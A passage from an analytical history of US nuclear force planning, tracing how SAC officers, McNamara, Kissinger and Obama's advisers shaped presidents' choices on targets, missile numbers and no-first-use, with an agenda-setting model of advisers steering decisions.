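SAC's defenders argue that it carried out the policy it was given. The foreword to *Bomber* states that Truman, Eisenhower and other leaders "dictated a strategy and policy" that SAC's bombers and missiles served. Edward Kaplan's *To Kill Nations* (2015) takes SAC's plans seriously as a strategy for winning a war. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing a Review of Kaplan and Another Kaplan* contrasts his empathy for Air Force officers with Fred Kaplan's more cynical view. But its reviewer expects Edward Kaplan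 to agree that competing bureaucratic interests shaped nuclear strategy, so he does not entirely disagree with Rosenberg.

There is good evidence that Eisenhower wanted to threaten all-out attack, the policy known as massive retaliation. In October 1953, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a graduated policy that would begin with attacks on enemy military forces and reserve unrestricted bombing for retaliation. Eisenhower preferred to keep the existing, less specific language. In a 1954 discussion of war aims, he said that "one simply could not be meticulous" about how to apply such terrible force. In 1960, Gates overruled most of the Joint Chiefs and told planners to treat any war with the Soviet Union as a general war.

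Rosenberg acknowledged in 1994 that the lack of limits on planning reflected Eisenhower's own views. Eisenhower believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one. He also knew that any sign of restraint would help Democrats who accused him of neglecting the country's defences. These views explain why SIOP-62 combined cities with military targets and offered almost no way to fight a smaller war, but not why the planners ignored fire or required so much damage to each building.

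SAC's case for its weapons numbers was stronger than its critics sometimes allowed. The planners did not include a specific allowance for weapons that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy at their bases, so of three weapons assigned to a target, only one or two might get off the ground. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a pre-emptive attack, despite its enormous death toll, would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic attack forces. An officer responsible for protecting American cities could conclude from that figure that the country needed more weapons, but it is also a reason to doubt that adding weapons could ever have made the country safe.

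Policy therefore explains the kind of attack that SAC planned, and SAC's procedures explain much of the attack's size. Their effects are hard to separate completely. Kistiakowsky found that SAC's war plans had influenced Study 2009. Eisenhower approved the study's main proposal, and SAC officers then followed it when they wrote SIOP-62, so they were obeying instructions that SAC had helped to shape.

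It is hard to say that the planners changed Eisenhower's mind, because there is no sign that he had ever decided how many weapons to aim at an airfield. His final goals of deterring an attack and surviving a war stayed the same. The planners supplied an instrumental objective that he had left mostly unspecified. His reaction in November suggests that he then accepted more destruction than he thought necessary, which would be deference. But he may also have thought that a plan that frightened him would frighten Soviet leaders, and he had less than two months left in office.

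The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy in a September 1961 briefing that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out any part would carry grave risks. They justified attacking both cities and military targets by citing Eisenhower's decision on Study 2009.

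## McNamara's missile numbers and assured destruction, 1961 to 1965

During his 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy criticised Eisenhower's defence policy and warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union had very few of these missiles. That month Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, recommended a force of 1,000 Minutemen, the Air Force's new land-based missile. The planned size of the force changed little over the next two years, although McNamara's reasons for it changed twice.

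### The missile gap

In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, a committee led by H. Rowan Gaither, a former president of the Ford Foundation, gave Eisenhower a secret report on the country's defences. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be able to destroy almost all of SAC's bombers on the ground. It recommended 600 American ICBMs instead of the 80 then planned. Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, helped write the report.

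Eisenhower largely resisted. According to *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), he agreed only to a slight increase in military spending, especially on missiles. He had already seen a similar alarm prove false. In 1954 and 1955, analysts and journalists predicted a large Soviet lead in bombers, but photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that even the sceptics had overestimated Soviet production. The U-2 flights also showed that the Soviet Union had deployed few missiles, but Eisenhower could not say so without revealing the flights. Three Democratic senators who hoped to become president, Kennedy, Stuart Symington and Lyndon Johnson, accused him of letting the country fall behind.

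In September 1961, the Air Force, whose estimates were among the highest, still thought the Soviet Union might have about 850 ICBMs by mid-1964. McNamara expected 200 to 400 by then and put the current number of launchers at 25 to 50 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. A new intelligence estimate that month lowered the current figure to between 10 and 25. Even that was probably too high, since The American Prospect (1994) reports a 1961 estimate of four missiles in place. At the end of June 1961, the United States had 42 ICBMs, 80 missiles on Polaris submarines and 1,720 bombers.

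In November, after the missile gap had disappeared, White House officials who reviewed McNamara's plan pointed out that the newer intelligence strengthened the case for a smaller force. McNamara kept the number at 1,000 missiles, which suggests that the gap was not Kennedy's only reason for wanting more.

### From 2,600 missiles to 1,000

Eisenhower's last plan set a goal of 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, an official account of the Kennedy years. McNamara planned 600 by the same date, 1,000 by mid-1967 and 1,200 by mid-1969. Of the 1,000, 900 would be in hardened underground silos and 100 on railway cars. The Air Force wanted 2,600 by mid-1967.

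For the fiscal 1963 budget, the Air Force asked for 600 more missiles in silos, while the heads of the Army and Navy each recommended at most 100, the number McNamara chose. The Joint Chiefs then agreed to request 300, three times the most that either the Army or Navy head had recommended separately.

McNamara argued that the services' larger missile and bomber forces would cost about $10 billion more over five years and yield "very little in terms of target destruction". In his calculations for mid-1967, he assumed that the Soviet Union had attacked first. These are some of the results under his middle set of assumptions.

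| Soviet target | Destroyed by McNamara's force | Destroyed by the services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Support airfields | 72% | 96% |
| Nuclear storage and production sites | 46% | 79% |
| Hardened missile sites | 7% | 25% |

The figures support McNamara on cities and bomber bases, which he ranked as the most important targets, but the larger force would have destroyed considerably more airfields, weapons stores and missile silos. Whether the extra missiles were worth buying therefore depended on which targets mattered, and McNamara had decided that before he compared the forces.

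In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, General LeMay, by now head of the Air Force, complained that McNamara's analysis had tested only one basic case and had averaged two extreme estimates of Soviet missiles. He also reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted the sections containing the analysis removed before McNamara's memorandum went to Kennedy, because they contained sensitive war planning information. Without those sections, Kennedy would have had little means of checking McNamara's numbers. The draft that reached the White House later that month still included them.

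Several of Kennedy's advisers thought the force was too large. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, confirmed in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* that he had believed in finite deterrence, the Navy's idea of keeping only as many weapons as the country needed to be sure of retaliating after an attack. Carl Kaysen, deputy to the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, joined the Budget Bureau in arguing for cuts to the missile programme, but they failed.

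### Congress, the services and the number

The White House review in November 1961 gathered the views of Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Bundy, Wiesner and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, among others. Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that all the reviewers agreed the country needed no more than McNamara proposed. Most thought his numbers already exceeded what could be "justified on purely military grounds". They asked, for example, why the country needed 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already under way could threaten about 150. But they warned Kennedy that even McNamara's plan might seem small to a public used to ever-growing missile forces.

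McNamara had already made one concession to the military. When the Joint Chiefs told him on 11 September that they were worried about losing nuclear strength as the old B-47 bombers were retired, he added five wings of B-47s to his plan.

Two years later, Kaysen suspected that the Minuteman total was a concession too. According to the Office of the Historian, he sent Bundy comments on 25 October 1963 about McNamara's latest draft. He wrote that the argument was only loosely connected to the numbers, which might mean that McNamara considered them "the minimum the Services will accept". Kaysen thought that 950 missiles could be justified as easily as the 1,200 then planned for 1969, but he did not press for a cut. A cut would save only $50 million in the coming year, and he did not want to give an issue to supporters of Barry Goldwater, the Republican senator who favoured a harder line against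 Moscow.

In December, budget director Kermit Gordon proposed that Johnson, who had just succeeded Kennedy, delay some of the missiles to save $571 million in new spending authority. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon listed the objections he expected, including that McNamara had already cut the Air Force's request and won the agreement of the other Chiefs, and that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget with no further strategic build-up.

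These documents are good evidence that politics made it hard to go below about 1,000 missiles. They are weaker evidence of how McNamara first arrived at the number, because neither Kaysen nor Gordon was reporting what McNamara had said. Kaysen was offering an interpretation, and Gordon was anticipating objections.

In a recording of 5 December 1962, published in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy told McNamara and Taylor that the existing bombers, submarines and missiles were enough to deter the Soviet Union. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he said. He kept building them, which looks like deference, but he may not have had a smaller number in mind. AccessWDUN's *Tapes* (2002), a news report on the same meeting, describes him as also worried about falling behind in the arms race.

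### Assured destruction

In 1961 McNamara justified the American nuclear force mainly by counterforce, the ability to strike back at Soviet bombers, missiles and bases while holding other weapons in reserve to threaten cities. He gradually lost faith in this approach because the Soviet Union was expected to put more of its missiles in hardened silos and submarines, where American weapons could not reliably destroy them.

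By the end of August 1963, McNamara's department was using a different test, called assured destruction. American forces had to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy so much of the Soviet Union that its leaders could not rationally choose to start a war. In September, according to Burr, McNamara gave Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a numerical standard: the ability to destroy 30 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of industrial capacity.

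Alain Enthoven, an economist who led McNamara's systems analysts, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later explained the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). By then the standard was 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. In a passage the State Department quotes, they called this standard a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and said the president and Congress had accepted it.

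Their figures measure an attack in megaton-equivalents, which compare weapons by the area they can destroy. By the two-thirds power rule, an eight-megaton bomb counts as four one-megaton bombs. The table shows the expected damage from weapons that survive a Soviet attack and reach their targets.

| Megaton-equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Industrial capacity destroyed |
|---|---|---|
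| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Going from 200 to 400 megaton-equivalents kills another 9 per cent of the population and destroys another 4 per cent of industry. Going from 400 to 800 kills a further 9 per cent but destroys only another 1 per cent of industry. Later weapons do less damage because the first ones have already hit the largest cities, where much of the population and industry is concentrated. McNamara's analysts looked for the point beyond which more weapons added little damage for their cost, and treated the damage at that point as enough.

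The row for 400 shows 30 per cent deaths, the same as the 1963 standard. But McNamara gave Congress these figures in 1968, so the table does not show how he chose the standard five years earlier. There is also no single obvious place to stop, because damage to industry levels off sharply after 200 while deaths keep rising, though more slowly, up to 1,600.

The curve also cannot show how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. It shows where additional weapons would add little destruction, which depends largely on how the Soviet population and industry were distributed. If the prospect of losing Moscow was enough to deter an attack, 400 megaton-equivalents was far too many. According to a critique published by Brookings (2012), this method's answer to a very difficult question about deterrence had only "apparent mathematical precision".

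### Was the standard fitted to the force?

In comments of October 1963, which the Office of the Historian reproduces, Kaysen compared the plans McNamara had made in three successive years. The missile totals below include Polaris and older ICBMs as well as Minuteman.

| Plan | Main justification | US missiles planned | High-urgency Soviet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Counterforce | 1,987 | 1,225 |
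| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 750 |

McNamara's own 1961 table adds up to 1,887 missiles instead of 1,987. With either total, the number of urgent targets fell by almost 40 per cent while the planned force stayed at about 2,000. Kaysen expected Enthoven to answer his criticism by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

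The standard also fits the planned force suspiciously well. McNamara's staff calculated the damage under expected and pessimistic conditions. The pessimistic assumptions included Soviet fallout shelters and missile defences, and less reliable American weapons. These are the pessimistic results from the department's August and November drafts, with deaths first and industrial damage second.

| Minuteman missiles in mid-1969 | August 1963 | November 1963 |
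|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% / 30% | 17% / 30% |
| 950 | 25% / 45% | 29% / 50% |
| 1,000 | not given | 30% / 51% |
| 1,200 | 30% / 51% | 32% / 53% |
| 1,400 | 33% / 55% | 33% / 54% |

In the August draft, the planned force of 1,200 would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 51 per cent of industry. Kaysen's summary of that draft defines assured destruction only as destroying a "sufficient fraction" of each. In September, McNamara told Taylor that 30 and 50 per cent were enough. He may have based this standard on what the planned force could do, or he may have picked two round numbers.

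The November figures showed that 1,000 missiles would meet the standard and that 950 would fall short by only one percentage point of deaths. Yet the plan for mid-1969 remained at 1,200, which is harder to explain if the standard determined the size of the force. McNamara later settled on 1,000, so the calculation may have had some delayed effect.

Gordon pointed out that under expected conditions the United States could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles, because its other forces would kill 50 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 57 per cent of Soviet industry. The case for Minuteman as a means of assured destruction therefore depended entirely on the pessimistic assumptions.

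Kaysen calculated how unlikely those assumptions were. He counted six of them and supposed that each had an even chance of being true. The chance that all six were true was then

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64,

or less than 2 per cent. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they were not entirely. A Soviet government that spent heavily on its forces might have more missiles, more accurate missiles and better defences all at once. But Kaysen had also been generous in giving each worst case an even chance.

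McNamara therefore seems to have chosen roughly how many missiles he wanted before he adopted assured destruction. The standard could still be useful. An official can reach a sensible number by instinct or bargaining and find a good reason for it afterwards, and that reason can still help keep the number from changing.

### A limit on the Air Force's requests

McNamara's defenders can point out that he used the assured destruction standard to refuse missiles. The standard doesn't explain his largest refusal, because he rejected the Air Force's request for 2,600 missiles two years before he adopted it. But in 1963 the Air Force was still asking for 250 or 750 more than 1,000. That year McNamara analysed assured destruction alongside the ability to limit damage and to strike first, and he concluded that the extra missiles would not "significantly improve the outcome of the war for us".

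A standard based on cities was easier to defend than one based on Soviet forces. In 1961 McNamara forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 1,100 hardened missile sites by 1967. Under a counterforce standard, every new site was a reason to buy more American missiles, much as new airfields had been for SAC's planners in the 1950s. The number of urban and industrial targets in his forecast stayed at 200.

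Taylor's 1961 memorandum shows the value of having any explicit standard. The reviewers could check McNamara's missile numbers against his assumptions, and they called the improvement in budgeting "literally revolutionary". They had no such analysis for the Army, so they could not say whether it needed 14 divisions, 16 or an entirely different number.

Assured destruction strengthened civilian control over the armed services, but the control went mainly to McNamara, who was also an adviser to the president. He presented his 1961 force as a middle course between a small deterrent aimed at cities and a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. Burr describes McNamara's case against the smaller force as "a sort of straw-man argument". In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs protested that neither they nor the Air Force recommended the first-strike force. According to the State Department,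 they also complained that McNamara's latest draft left out part of a passage it quoted from an Air Force study. McNamara, like the generals he was trying to control, could influence a president's choice by how he presented the alternatives.

The limit was also on missiles, not warheads. By the summer of 1964, Air Force science advisers were writing favourably about putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the government, saw that this would matter most if the number of missiles was fixed. Tests of Minuteman missiles with multiple warheads began in 1968.

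## Presidents who asked for different nuclear options, from Nixon to Obama

McNamara presented his missile force as a middle course between two alternatives that he had described himself. An adviser who writes the option set can steer a president in this way without changing what the president wants. Suppose that a president wants 40 bombers but may only accept or reject a single proposal. If rejecting it would leave the country with no bombers, the president will accept any number up to 80, because 80 is no further from 40 than 0 is. If rejecting it would leave 30, the president will accept no more than 50. When the fallback is *q* bombers, and *q* is below 40, the largest acceptable proposal is

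40 + (40 − *q*) = 80 − *q*.

The example assumes that ten bombers too many are exactly as bad as ten too few.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, proved that, in general, officials who put spending proposals to local voters can win approval for a larger budget when the fallback is worse. In one example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge and will demolish the old one to build it. The old bridge's condition doesn't affect the best size for the new one, but voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is bad.

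In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes what happens if a proposal is rejected, and the official cannot change it. A president, however, often learns from advisers what rejection would lead to. Suppose a president wants 40 bombers and would really be left with 30 if he rejected the proposal. An adviser who convinces him that he would be left with none can win approval for 80 instead of 50. The president still wants 40 and isn't deferring to the adviser's judgement about how many the country needs.

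A longer list of options does not necessarily help the president. If the choices are 0, 75 and 200 bombers, the president will pick 75, much as if the adviser had proposed 75 alone. The four courses in NSC-68 came close to this familiar pattern of one acceptable choice between two extremes.

Presidents can send a proposal back and ask for another, which voters in the model cannot do. This should help a president, who decides alone, provided that somebody is able and willing to write a different option. Repeated proposals can instead favour the proposer when the decision belongs to many voters with different preferences. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that under fairly broad conditions, someone who can keep making proposals to a legislature gets their favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback.

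### Five ways to fight a nuclear war

*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examined each president's experience with the system for ordering a nuclear attack. It found that presidents were generally horrified by the nuclear plans they inherited, especially those for total nuclear war.

Richard Nixon heard his first briefing on the SIOP on 27 January 1969, a week after he took office. The first SIOP had been a plan for one massive attack, but under Kennedy's influence planners had divided it into five options. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives the approximate size of these options in 1971.

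| Type of attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces and command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | The same, plus conventional forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All of these, plus urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and conventional forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, plus urban industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

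A president could hold back strikes on particular countries or on the command centres in Moscow and Beijing, but even the smallest attack in the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, used about three quarters as many weapons as the largest. By 1973 the smallest option still used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Commanders overseas had their own plans for limited nuclear strikes, but no national policy defined the purpose of these.

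Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* reports that the briefing "appalled" Nixon, according to a member of the National Security Council staff. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had advocated limited nuclear options in a 1957 book. He now asked the Pentagon for "smaller packages" that a president could use to signal resolve in a crisis. He later warned that without them the president might be paralysed, with nothing to order except an all-out attack.

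The Joint Chiefs answered that the SIOP was sound and that carrying out only a small part of it would be dangerous. If the United States struck a few Soviet missile bases, Moscow might launch its other vulnerable weapons before it lost them, and these could destroy American forces that the rest of the plan needed. The Chiefs also thought that planning small strikes would make the Soviet Union less afraid of the United States. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the report's covering memorandum.

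The Chiefs had an interest in keeping their plan, but officials without that interest shared their doubts. Ivan Selin, a civilian at the Pentagon, did not expect the Soviets to attack selectively. R. Jack Smith, the head of analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency, expected an irrational response once nuclear weapons began to land.

SAC also kept information from Kissinger. He visited its headquarters in March 1970 to learn more about the plan. Its commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported afterwards in a cable that his staff had "deliberately" not gone into certain aspects of the plan. This is unusually direct evidence of officers limiting what a president's adviser could know.

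### Five years to a directive

Nixon was partly responsible for the delay. In July 1970, when Kissinger raised the need to reform what he called the "horror strategy", Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, commissioned an analysis from the Joint Chiefs the next month, but they didn't finish it until the following spring.

Early in 1972, Laird set up a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research. The White House was pressing Laird to change the plan, but he also had a practical reason to do so. The United States was deploying missiles that each carried several warheads, thousands in all, to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A coming treaty would ban nearly all such defences, so planners would have to find new targets for the warheads.

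Foster's panel proposed limited strikes to send a signal or gain a local advantage, larger strikes on selected forces, and major attacks much like those already in the SIOP. Another review in 1973 endorsed the approach but found "no guarantee that escalation can be controlled". That December, Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, sent him a paper warning against relying too much on nuclear weapons and being too confident that a war could be controlled. Kissinger called it a good paper but disagreed with much of it.

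In his January 1974 memorandum *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger asked Nixon to approve a directive. He told Nixon that no president had given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict and that the Joint Chiefs had developed the only national options. This slightly overstated the case, because Eisenhower had approved a mix of targets and a delivery standard in 1960. Kissinger did not mention Lord's objections or the Chiefs' argument that small options would weaken deterrence. Nixon wrote "RN will sign" beside the recommendation and signed the directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 242, on 17 January, almost five years after the briefing that had appalled him.

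Kissinger was an adviser too, and he had wanted limited options long before he worked for Nixon. Nixon repeatedly told Congress that he disliked having no alternative to mass destruction, so Kissinger probably did not create the objective. But he kept pursuing it when Nixon was occupied with other things, and he decided which doubts to pass on.

In April 1974, James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defence, turned the directive into instructions for the planners. The National Security Archive presents the document as an example of civilians trying to direct war planning. But the instructions kept some of SAC's old methods. Planners still had to reach up to a 90 per cent expectation of damage on some targets, and higher on others, and they still counted damage from blast but not from fire. The instructions covered large attacks in detail but were vague about limited ones.

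### What the planners could not supply

The first war plan written under the new directive took effect in early 1976 and still consisted mainly of large attacks. Kissinger had already complained in mid-1975 that he had spent years asking for a war plan and that "they can't do it". Some of this was slack in the ordinary sense. Pentagon planners stalled, and some of them questioned whether civilians should be involved in targeting at all.

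But the officers could fairly reply that nobody had told them what a limited strike was supposed to achieve. In 1977 Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded a Pentagon report on this problem in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. Planners knew how to judge whether a strike would help to defend an area, but they had no comparable way to judge whether it would persuade an enemy government to stop fighting, which depends on the crisis and on what the president wants from it. So they had designed most of the limited options to be militarily useful. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, recommended that Carter define the political objectives, and Carter wrote "ok" in the margin.

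Kissinger's own requests were hard to satisfy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* describes a 1974 memorandum that records his concern that many of the new options were "too timid". He now thought a nuclear strike needed a decisive military effect to make the enemy stop, and that a mild one might encourage the enemy to continue or respond in kind. An officer who had spent two years making attacks smaller could reasonably have been unsure how small Kissinger wanted them.

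Planners could not deliver some of what the White House wanted. A Pentagon study begun in 1969 had concluded that American command centres did not combine the capability and survivability needed for a limited nuclear war. Keeping a war limited also depended on the Soviet Union recognising an attack as limited and choosing to respond in kind. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor at SAC, doubted in 1973 that the Soviets would see an attack as limited if it used more than a few missiles.

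The changes to the major attacks ran into a similar obstacle. Kissinger had told Nixon that these attacks would no longer seek the "wholesale destruction" of people and industry, but would target the structures that made the Soviet Union a great power. According to the 1977 report, the first plan written to the new criteria lowered expected Soviet deaths by only about 2 per cent. Most of the political, economic and military institutions on the new target list were in heavily populated areas.

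Brown also reported that officials had never fully carried out several parts of the 1974 directive, including those on crisis management and presidential review of the plans. Burr writes that later plans did include smaller strikes, using between 2 and 120 weapons, which was close to what Kissinger had first wanted.

### Fewer targets after the Cold War

The target list kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it held about 16,000 targets. By 1991 a Pentagon review had cut it to about 7,000, according to Kristensen's *The Matrix of Deterrence* (2001). The reviewers examined whether the targets already in the SIOP were needed, whereas most earlier attempts to change the plan had tried to add options.

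Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the cuts. *The Phoenix Study*, a summary of SAC's last study of its forces, reports that Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, ordered a drastic reduction in the number of warheads in the attack options and that 2,500 targets came off the list. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reports that military leaders rather than civilians asked for the latest review, which the Joint Chiefs endorsed and sent to Cheney. Both may be right, since the work took several years and the newspaper may have described only its last stage. The end of Soviet control over Eastern Europe had also removed the reason for many targets. Planners had lowered the number of targets only twice before in 45 years, and never by so much.

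Cutting the list did not change how planners turned targets into weapons. SAC's 1991 study used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every 8 aim points, to allow for those that would fail to arrive. At that rate, the 6,000 warheads permitted by a treaty signed in July 1991 could cover

6,000 ÷ 2.5 = 2,400 aim points.

Under a later limit of 3,500 warheads, the force would cover 1,400 targets. Anyone who accepted the rule and the target list could hardly argue for a smaller force.

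In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large nuclear cuts without waiting for negotiations. US Strategic Command, which replaced SAC in June 1992, regarded such initiatives as a source of confusion. That November its officers briefed Cheney and Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on the forces it preferred under a new agreement with Russia. Kristensen concludes that this force "essentially became" the US nuclear posture. It shaped START II, an arms treaty that never came into force, and Bill Clinton's 1994 review of nuclear policy.

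A 1993 study by the command helps explain its success. The analysts imposed a "penalty" on smaller forces for each capability they lost, so deep cuts were bound to score badly. Few people in the White House or Congress had read the SIOP or understood the method behind it, and presidents' instructions were too vague to settle such details.

Kristensen cautions that the command did not dictate policy and was not the only influence on it. Bush had already signed the agreement with Russia when the command gave its briefing, so its officers were recommending how to work within a political limit. Their influence is clearest in the choice of weapons to keep and in the later resistance to deeper cuts.

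### Obama's first review

Barack Obama's presidency offers a better test of deference than the earlier cases because he clearly stated what he wanted before the military had drawn up any options for him. In Prague in April 2009, less than three months into his presidency, he called for a world without nuclear weapons, though he said it might not come in his lifetime. In the meantime he wanted a smaller arsenal and less reliance on it.

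Friend and Weiner (2022), in *Principals with Agency*, describe three attempts to turn this preference into policy. Their account relies heavily on Fred Kaplan's research and an interview with Jon Wolfsthal, an arms control adviser to Obama who favoured deeper changes, so it may explain the military's reasons less fully than Wolfsthal's.

The Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of what nuclear weapons are for, came first. Obama rejected an early draft as too traditional, and the work passed from Brad Roberts to Jim Miller, a Pentagon official who had written his doctoral thesis on radical reductions. The main dispute was over "no first use", a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to an attack. Obama, Miller and Vice President Joe Biden leaned towards this promise or a related one, "sole purpose", which would reserve nuclear weapons for responding to a nuclear attack.

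Defence Secretary Robert Gates, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, opposed both policies. They feared that a promise would reduce flexibility, worry allies who relied on American protection, and make it harder to strike targets that might soon disappear. Obama himself suggested a compromise. The review, published in April 2010, called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, which left room for other roles.

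Obama did win a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none and complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His officials also expected more chances to change policy when they implemented the review.

### Numbers first, consequences second

The next chance came in November 2011, when Obama ordered a review of the employment guidance, the instructions on what the military's nuclear plans must be able to do. A treaty with Russia already limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and he wanted to go lower.

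Obama's staff remembered the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, when the military had given him several options but only the one it preferred was obviously suitable. This time the National Security Council staff wrote the nuclear options. They gave the military specific numbers of warheads and asked what each number would mean for targeting. In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the president's side now made the proposals.

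The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, were reluctant to do the analysis. General Robert Kehler, Chilton's successor, briefed civilian officials on the war plan over four months. Wolfsthal argued for sizing the force only to deter threats to the country's existence, and outside groups supplied their own analysis of targeting. The military eventually calculated that fewer than 1,550 warheads could cover all the necessary targets if new guidelines concentrated on key facilities.

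Kehler and the service chiefs nevertheless said they would publicly endorse cuts only if Russia made similar ones. This was consistent with their analysis, since they could conclude that 1,550 warheads were more than the targets required and still oppose giving some up without getting anything in return. But whether to make cuts without Russia was Obama's decision, and it was as much about diplomacy as about military needs.

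Obama made no further cuts. According to Kaplan, he feared losing the Joint Chiefs' support for other policies if he defied them. Such a fear could matter even when a president has the option he wants. Suppose that, for the president in the opening example, overruling the chiefs is as bad as missing the target by 15 bombers. The president could order 40 against their advice, but will accept any number up to 55 that they are willing to endorse. The chiefs make the president's own choice less attractive by withholding their endorsement, much as a bad fallback would.

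Obama may also have had his own reason to wait for Russia, since he had ordered the review partly to prepare for another round of negotiations. But nothing in Friend and Weiner's account suggests that the chiefs persuaded him the country needed 1,550 warheads.

### The last attempt

In the summer of 2016, Obama tried again. He considered no first use and a cut in the number of land-based missiles. Critics thought these missiles especially dangerous because a president warned of an attack might have to launch them or risk losing them, even though the warning could be mistaken. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, campaigned for no first use, and Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, supported it. Holdren's office also drew up ways to spend less on new missiles.

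Obama asked his secretary of defence, Ash Carter, to analyse specific missile cuts. Carter at first refused, saying the size of the arsenal was already settled. The Air Force opposed cuts and argued that delaying the new missiles would cost more, because it would have to replace parts in the old ones. Obama kept the missiles and did not delay the programme.

Obama again gave way on no first use, after cabinet secretaries led the opposition to it. Ash Carter, the secretary of defense, and Ernest Moniz, the secretary of energy, whose department builds the warheads, both opposed it. John Kerry, the secretary of state, sided with them because allies doubted American promises to defend their countries. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, played only a minor role at the decisive meeting, according to Kaplan.

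Obama still favoured both changes in 2016, after seven years of contrary advice. His advisers therefore had not changed his final goal, and they probably had not changed his beliefs either. The remaining explanation is deference, although the generals were not the most prominent members of the coalition he deferred to in 2016.

### Deference as a choice

Friend and Weiner conclude from Obama's experience that leaders choose to defer to the military, mostly because opposing it is politically damaging and agreeing with it is useful. A common explanation is that civilians give way because they lack information. If that were the main reason, presidents with other sources of expertise should give way less often. Obama yielded even though scientists, former officials, outside analysts and the military's own calculations supported his position.

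They compare his reviews with two other cases. Special operations forces, the small units that carry out raids and other unconventional missions, had a near-monopoly on knowledge of their own work. Under George W. Bush, they convinced civilians that they should be an independent force for hunting terrorists. Knowledge of cyber operations was much more widespread, including among private companies. Yet Obama, who at first emphasised defence and resilience, came to accept offensive operations as well.

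In all three cases, policy moved towards what the military wanted, but the leaders' minds did not change in the same way. Bush's secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, began his term neither for nor against special operations forces and came to share their view of their mission, so he formed a new belief about means rather than overriding a preference of his own. Obama may have changed his mind about cyber operations too, although most of that debate remains secret. Friend and Weiner call all three cases deference because they define it broadly as yielding to another's judgement. Only the nuclear reviews clearly fit the narrower meaning, in which the leader still wants something else.

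Friend and Weiner's strongest evidence that Obama had a choice is that he overruled the same kinds of officials on other matters. He cut the defence budget against Gates's wishes in 2009, 2010 and 2011. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had publicly accepted that the defence budget should help to reduce the deficit, so Obama had some support from the military. Friend and Weiner also point to his insistence on deciding nuclear questions through a committee of cabinet members, when he could have used another procedure to seek a different result. The committee gave his opponents a hearing and left out the White House staff who agreed with him.

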